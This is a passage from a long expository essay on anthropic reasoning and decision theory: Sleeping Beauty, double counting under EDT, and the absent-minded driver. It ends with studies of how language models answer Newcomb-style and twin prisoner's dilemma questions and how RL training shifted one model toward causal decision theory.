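Jesse Clifton, in a comment on the posts, preferred the answer of 1/2. If you draw a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold ten balls or a hundred, you don't conclude that a hundred is ten times as likely because there would then be ten times as many balls you could have drawn. Clifton could not see why "I" should be a draw from all possible people when the ball is a draw only from the balls in the actual urn. Using the narrowest reference class means treating yourself like the ball, and Clifton was willing to accept the odd conclusion about the jackets that follows.

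Carlsmith made a similar tradeoff with the Presumptuous Philosopher. He thought the conclusion was worth accepting for a simple theory that avoids reference classes and Adam's apparent power over the deer. He also credited Shulman with the point that nobody should be certain of SIA, which considerably lowers the philosopher's confidence. If you are 50% confident in SIA, and would otherwise consider the two theories of physics equally likely, you should be only about 75% confident in the larger universe.

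Carlsmith largely agreed with Armstrong that many things affect a bet, including decision theory, concern for copies and any plan you would have wanted to follow. But he concluded that an agent can follow the plan that was best beforehand and still believe what SIA implies. An evidential decision theorist can be 50% sure of heads, demand better odds because a copy will also lose on tails, and still expect heads half of the time on leaving the room. Similarly, in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a person who wants to take only one can do so without pretending not to see what the boxes contain.

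Unlike Armstrong, Carlsmith wanted anthropic probabilities for more than making decisions. He wanted to know whether there is a multiverse, or whether many copies of him exist somewhere, and he did not think those were questions about betting. The drawback of separating anthropic beliefs from decisions, as Dai had complained in 2001, is that the beliefs do not affect what the agent chooses. Carlsmith answered that planning also requires beliefs, and that the prior from which an updateless agent plans may raise anthropic questions too.

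### Counting the same evidence twice

Paul Christiano found that updating and EDT can conflict even when nobody's existence is in doubt. *EDT with updating double counts* considers a mathematical statement that you think is 50% likely to be true. You check it with a calculator that is 99% reliable, and the calculator outputs "true". You must then decide whether to accept a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The universe is so large that N copies of you face the same decision with their own calculators, and you care about their total winnings.

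If it is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win a total of $0.99N. If it is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and they lose a total of $10N. The value of accepting depends on whether you update first:

- without updating: ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N, or about −$4.5N
- after updating to 99%: 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about +$0.88N

An agent that does not update accepts bets at odds of up to 99 to one, which match the calculator's reliability. An agent that updates accepts odds of up to 99 × 99, or 9,801 to one, as if it were 99.99% sure. It counts the calculator's evidence twice, once in the probability that the statement is true and again in the number of copies who collect if it is. An evidential thirder who pays 80 cents for Beauty's ticket makes the same mistake.

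Christiano concluded that someone who follows EDT should not update before calculating expected utility, because EDT already counts the copies. On his account, Bayesian updating describes what happens inside that calculation.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, replied that an agent may do both. He started from Briggs's bets, which cost an evidential thirder about $5 however the coin lands. If Beauty can commit on Sunday to refusing the bet offered at each waking, she will, and nobody can exploit her. If she cannot, she will wake up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads and that on tails her choice also settles what she does on the other day. Given those beliefs, the bet is good. DiGiovanni saw no reason for her to choose as though it were still Sunday, because the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist.

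This argument is more persuasive for the incubator than for Beauty. Beauty existed on Sunday, when the waking bet had an expected value of ½ × $10 − ½ × $20, or −$5, and she would have paid nearly $5 to stop the bookmaker offering it. A person in the incubator never had a point of view from before the experiment, and DiGiovanni in effect rejects Armstrong's principle that such people should act as if they had.

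He also argued that refusing to update can lead to bad bets. An agent may skip the update to avoid counting its copies twice, and then fail to count them at all. Suppose God offers everyone with a red jacket a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If you do not update, you consider heads and tails equally likely. If you also care only about your own money, or doubt that the other nine will choose as you do, the deal seems to be worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. Before the toss, however, each person had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the jacket on heads, so accepting was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −25 cents. Someone who updates gives heads a probability of 1/11, values the deal at about −45 cents and refuses.

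DiGiovanni also objected more broadly to using bets to choose beliefs. Few people are certain of EDT, and the double counting disappears for an agent that cares only about itself. If you had to choose your beliefs to avoid bad bets, you would have to revise your estimate of the universe's size whenever you became more altruistic or changed your mind about Newcomb's problem. He could think of no other subject in which beliefs should depend on values like this.

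Lukas Finnveden thought a different example was decisive against combining SIA with EDT. You have $10 that you can give to charity or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. You consider a plan to buy the ticket and, if you win, make a thousand copies of yourself in your present state of mind, still wondering whether to adopt the plan. If you adopt it, SIA gives winning a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing a weight of 0.99, so you should be 91% sure that you will win and expect the charity to get $91. Without the copies, you would expect it to get $1. This is close to the trick Finney described in 1997, except that here the agent gives up real money because of it.

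Clifton agreed that the plan was bad but blamed EDT. Making copies does not make the ticket more likely to win. It only makes learning that you are following the plan better news for someone in your position. An agent that considers what its decision would change, as in TDT or FDT, would not make the copies, so Clifton suggested keeping the update and replacing EDT. This solves the lottery problem but not the calculator problem, because an agent using FDT also controls what all its copies do and, after updating, would still accept odds of 9,801 to one. Clifton did not think that was obviously wrong.

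Dai raised another objection to DiGiovanni. An agent that expects its future self to act against its present wishes has a reason to make itself updateless. Over time, most agents in the universe will probably descend from agents that have done so, and it seemed strange to Dai that almost nobody would update anthropically if doing so were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would not update because an ancestor had committed them to it, and he had no such ancestor. He would make himself updateless too if he could, but only from his prior at that moment, which would reflect everything he had already learned.

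Dai then asked why a person should use the prior they happen to have on the day they become updateless. Someone who becomes updateless in 2030 could honour the resolution they would have made in 2024, or the one they would have made at fifteen if they had heard of the idea. People do not have a fixed decision theory that could settle this. He said his position was essentially unchanged since he wrote about selfish values in 2011. In another LessWrong discussion, he said he was too confused about how to apply UDT or FDT to recommend using them in practice, and that he relied mostly on other things, including ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

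FHI closed in April 2024, soon after DiGiovanni's post. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. DiGiovanni had done his work at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Polaris Research Institute.

In 2026 the discussion under Christiano's post turned to whether an evidential agent could safely learn mathematics. Suppose two independent statements each have a probability of 1/2. One copy of you will prove the first statement if it is true, and another copy will do the same for the second. Anyone who finds a proof may bet that both statements are true, winning $1 if they are and losing $1.50 if not. Once you have your proof, the chance that both are true is 1/2. If they are, the other copy also has a proof and will bet as you do, so accepting seems to be worth ½ × $2 − ½ ×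 $1.50 = 25 cents. But beforehand there was a 1/4 chance that both copies would win and a 1/2 chance that one would lose, so accepting was worth ¼ × $2 − ½ × $1.50 = −25 cents. A reader noticed that this was almost the same as the Dutch book Conitzer had built against evidential halfers, with proofs in place of coloured rooms. An agent that responds by never updating would need some other way to use a proof.

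### The absent-minded driver

A game theory puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997 shows more exactly which combinations of belief and choice lead back to the original plan. Dai wrote about it for LessWrong in 2009 in *The absent minded driver*. A driver reaches intersection X and, if he continues, intersection Y. The two look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

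If he continues with probability p at any intersection he meets, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3. If he never used chance he could get at most 1, by always continuing.

Now he is at an intersection and wonders which. If he follows the plan, he reaches X on every trip and Y on two-thirds of trips, so SIA gives X a probability of 3/5. Suppose he holds that figure fixed and chooses p again for both intersections. He maximises

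3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

and the answer is 1/3. The plan that seemed best at the start no longer does, although he has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn.

One mistake here is treating the chance of being at X as fixed, when it depends on p. The chance is 1/(1 + p), which changes the expression to (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53, still not 2/3. A reader of Dai's post explained that this version counts each trip that reaches Y twice, once for each intersection, although the driver is paid only once. An evidential thirder would calculate it this way, and the same double counting occurs in the calculator bet.

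A causal decision theorist instead asks what would happen if he changed his choice only at this intersection. At X, continuing is worth 4 − 3p, since he will continue from Y with probability p, and leaving is worth 0. At Y, continuing is worth 3 less than leaving. With SIA's probabilities and p at 2/3, continuing gains him

3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0.

The driver has no reason to depart from the plan. SSA instead gives X a probability of 2/3, so continuing seems to gain him 1/3, and he drives on too often. The combinations that worked for Beauty's ticket also work here.

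| | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Dai discussed a version of the causal approach by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, and asked why they had not told the driver to remember the plan and carry it out, as an agent using UDT would. He suspected that they had in mind people, not an AI that can adopt any decision theory. Their approach also fails to give a stable choice when the driver cannot randomise. A driver who expects to continue at every exit wants to leave, and one who expects to leave at every exit wants to continue, even though always continuing is the best plan available.

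But Dai was not satisfied with UDT either, because it gives the right answer without using the probability of being at X, which he thought should play some part. In the comments, he said he wanted a general method that makes the right decisions and, if possible, also makes sense as an account of belief.

### Treating a prediction as a place you might be

Game theorists call forgetful agents like the driver players with imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that if everything that depends on such an agent's choice is an exact copy of the agent, the best plan is always acceptable to a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later showed that this kind of decision theorist would accept exactly those plans whose expected payoff would not rise, to first order, with a small shift towards any available action. In the driver's case, the causal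 gain from continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 4 − 6p is the slope of the plan's expected payoff.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) whether this could be extended to predictors, who are not copies. In Newcomb's problem, as in counterfactual mugging, you might be a simulation the predictor is running. If you give that a probability of 1/2, taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, even to a causal decision theorist.

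The anthropic rule matters when the predictor is less reliable, for example when she is right 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model her as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates you and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. You therefore choose once on heads and twice on tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

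With a million dollars at stake, both take one box. Suppose instead that the opaque box may hold $2,500 and the transparent one still holds $1,000. Taking one box is then better by:

- judged beforehand: 0.75 × $2,500 − (0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000) = $250
- for a causal thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167
- for a causal halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

The thirder's figure is two-thirds of the first figure, whatever the prizes are, so she always agrees with the best plan. The halfer takes both boxes and does worse.

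The method covers more complicated cases too. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with a drug to erase her memory in between. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

No simple copy behaves like that. But Theodora could get the same result by simulating Dorothea three times, then doing what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora's two choices require six simulations, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. The best plan is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and a causal decision theorist with those beliefs can accept it.

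But she can also accept cooperating 36% of the time, which is the worst plan of all, or never cooperating. Under either plan, no small change at a single place seems to help. Neal's marble players could get stuck with a bad plan in the same way. The theorem shows that updating on your position is compatible with the best plan, but an agent that wants to find that plan still has to compare whole policies.

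Cooper and colleagues extended the result to any problem in which the other parts of the world respond smoothly to the agent's policy, even without actual simulations. The result fails when the response changes abruptly, and for some such problems they found that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief could always make CDT compatible with the best plan. The approach also assumes that an agent who might be a simulation wants the real agent to get the money. The selfish person in front of the bomb does not care about that and would choose differently.

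### Putting the questions to language models

By late 2024, researchers could put these questions to AI systems directly. That December, Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set now has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer and test whether a model can reason about the theories; random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 ask which theory a model favours, for example through whether it would take one box.

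More capable models were more likely to take one box, whether Oesterheld and colleagues measured capability by their own questions or by general tests, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post from early 2026. The correlation does not show that one-boxing is right, since models learn from a lot of text by people who favour it. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, gave 64 problems to 15 models. On average, 84% of the 5,760 responses supported EDT. But the models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of the apparent preference may be difficulty in applying CDT.

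The 2026 post also reports an informal poll of seven leading models. All seven answered 1/3 to Sleeping Beauty and took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the million dollars was cut to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and the other models that answered did not. DeepSeek calculated that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010. Grok made the same calculation and still took one box. All the models that answered a smoking version of the chewing-gum problem chose to smoke, which suggests something closer to FDT than to simple EDT. Changes in wording altered how confident the models were. None of the questions tested whether a model would combine its answers and pay 80 cents for Beauty's ticket.

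In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials for each decision. Without that information, every model except the oldest almost always refused to cooperate. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.

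The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, and seldom the other player's welfare. To describe it, Kundu and colleagues defined an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is ordinary game theory, and when b is 1, the players choose as exact copies would. With payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, cooperation is stable if 5 is at least b × 1 + (1 − b) × 6, so b must be at least 0.2. That matches the 20 percentage points Yudkowsky's agents needed. However, Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

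Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably. Training can, however, shift a model's attitudes towards causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both refused. If only one refused, that player got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, scored each answer against the other fifteen and reinforced those that did better than average.

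If eight of the sixteen cooperate, a cooperator averages −1/15 of a point and a refuser 16/15. Refusers do better than cooperators in any mixed group, but a group does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone refuses. The scoring compares each answer with the others held fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist compares acts. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all of 100 trials. The experimenters chose conditions that would make the effect easy to see, and did not estimate its size in the training of commercial models.

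A reader of Christiano's post thought training could also produce the double counting. Suppose a hundred copies have calculators, and each copy that bets receives the whole group's winnings as its training reward. When the statement is true, 99 copies bet and win $1 each, so each gets a reward of 99, for a total of 9,801. When it is false, one copy bets and loses $1,000, so it gets a penalty of 1,000. The group loses money on average, but the rewards for betting far outweigh the penalties, so the copies learn to bet.
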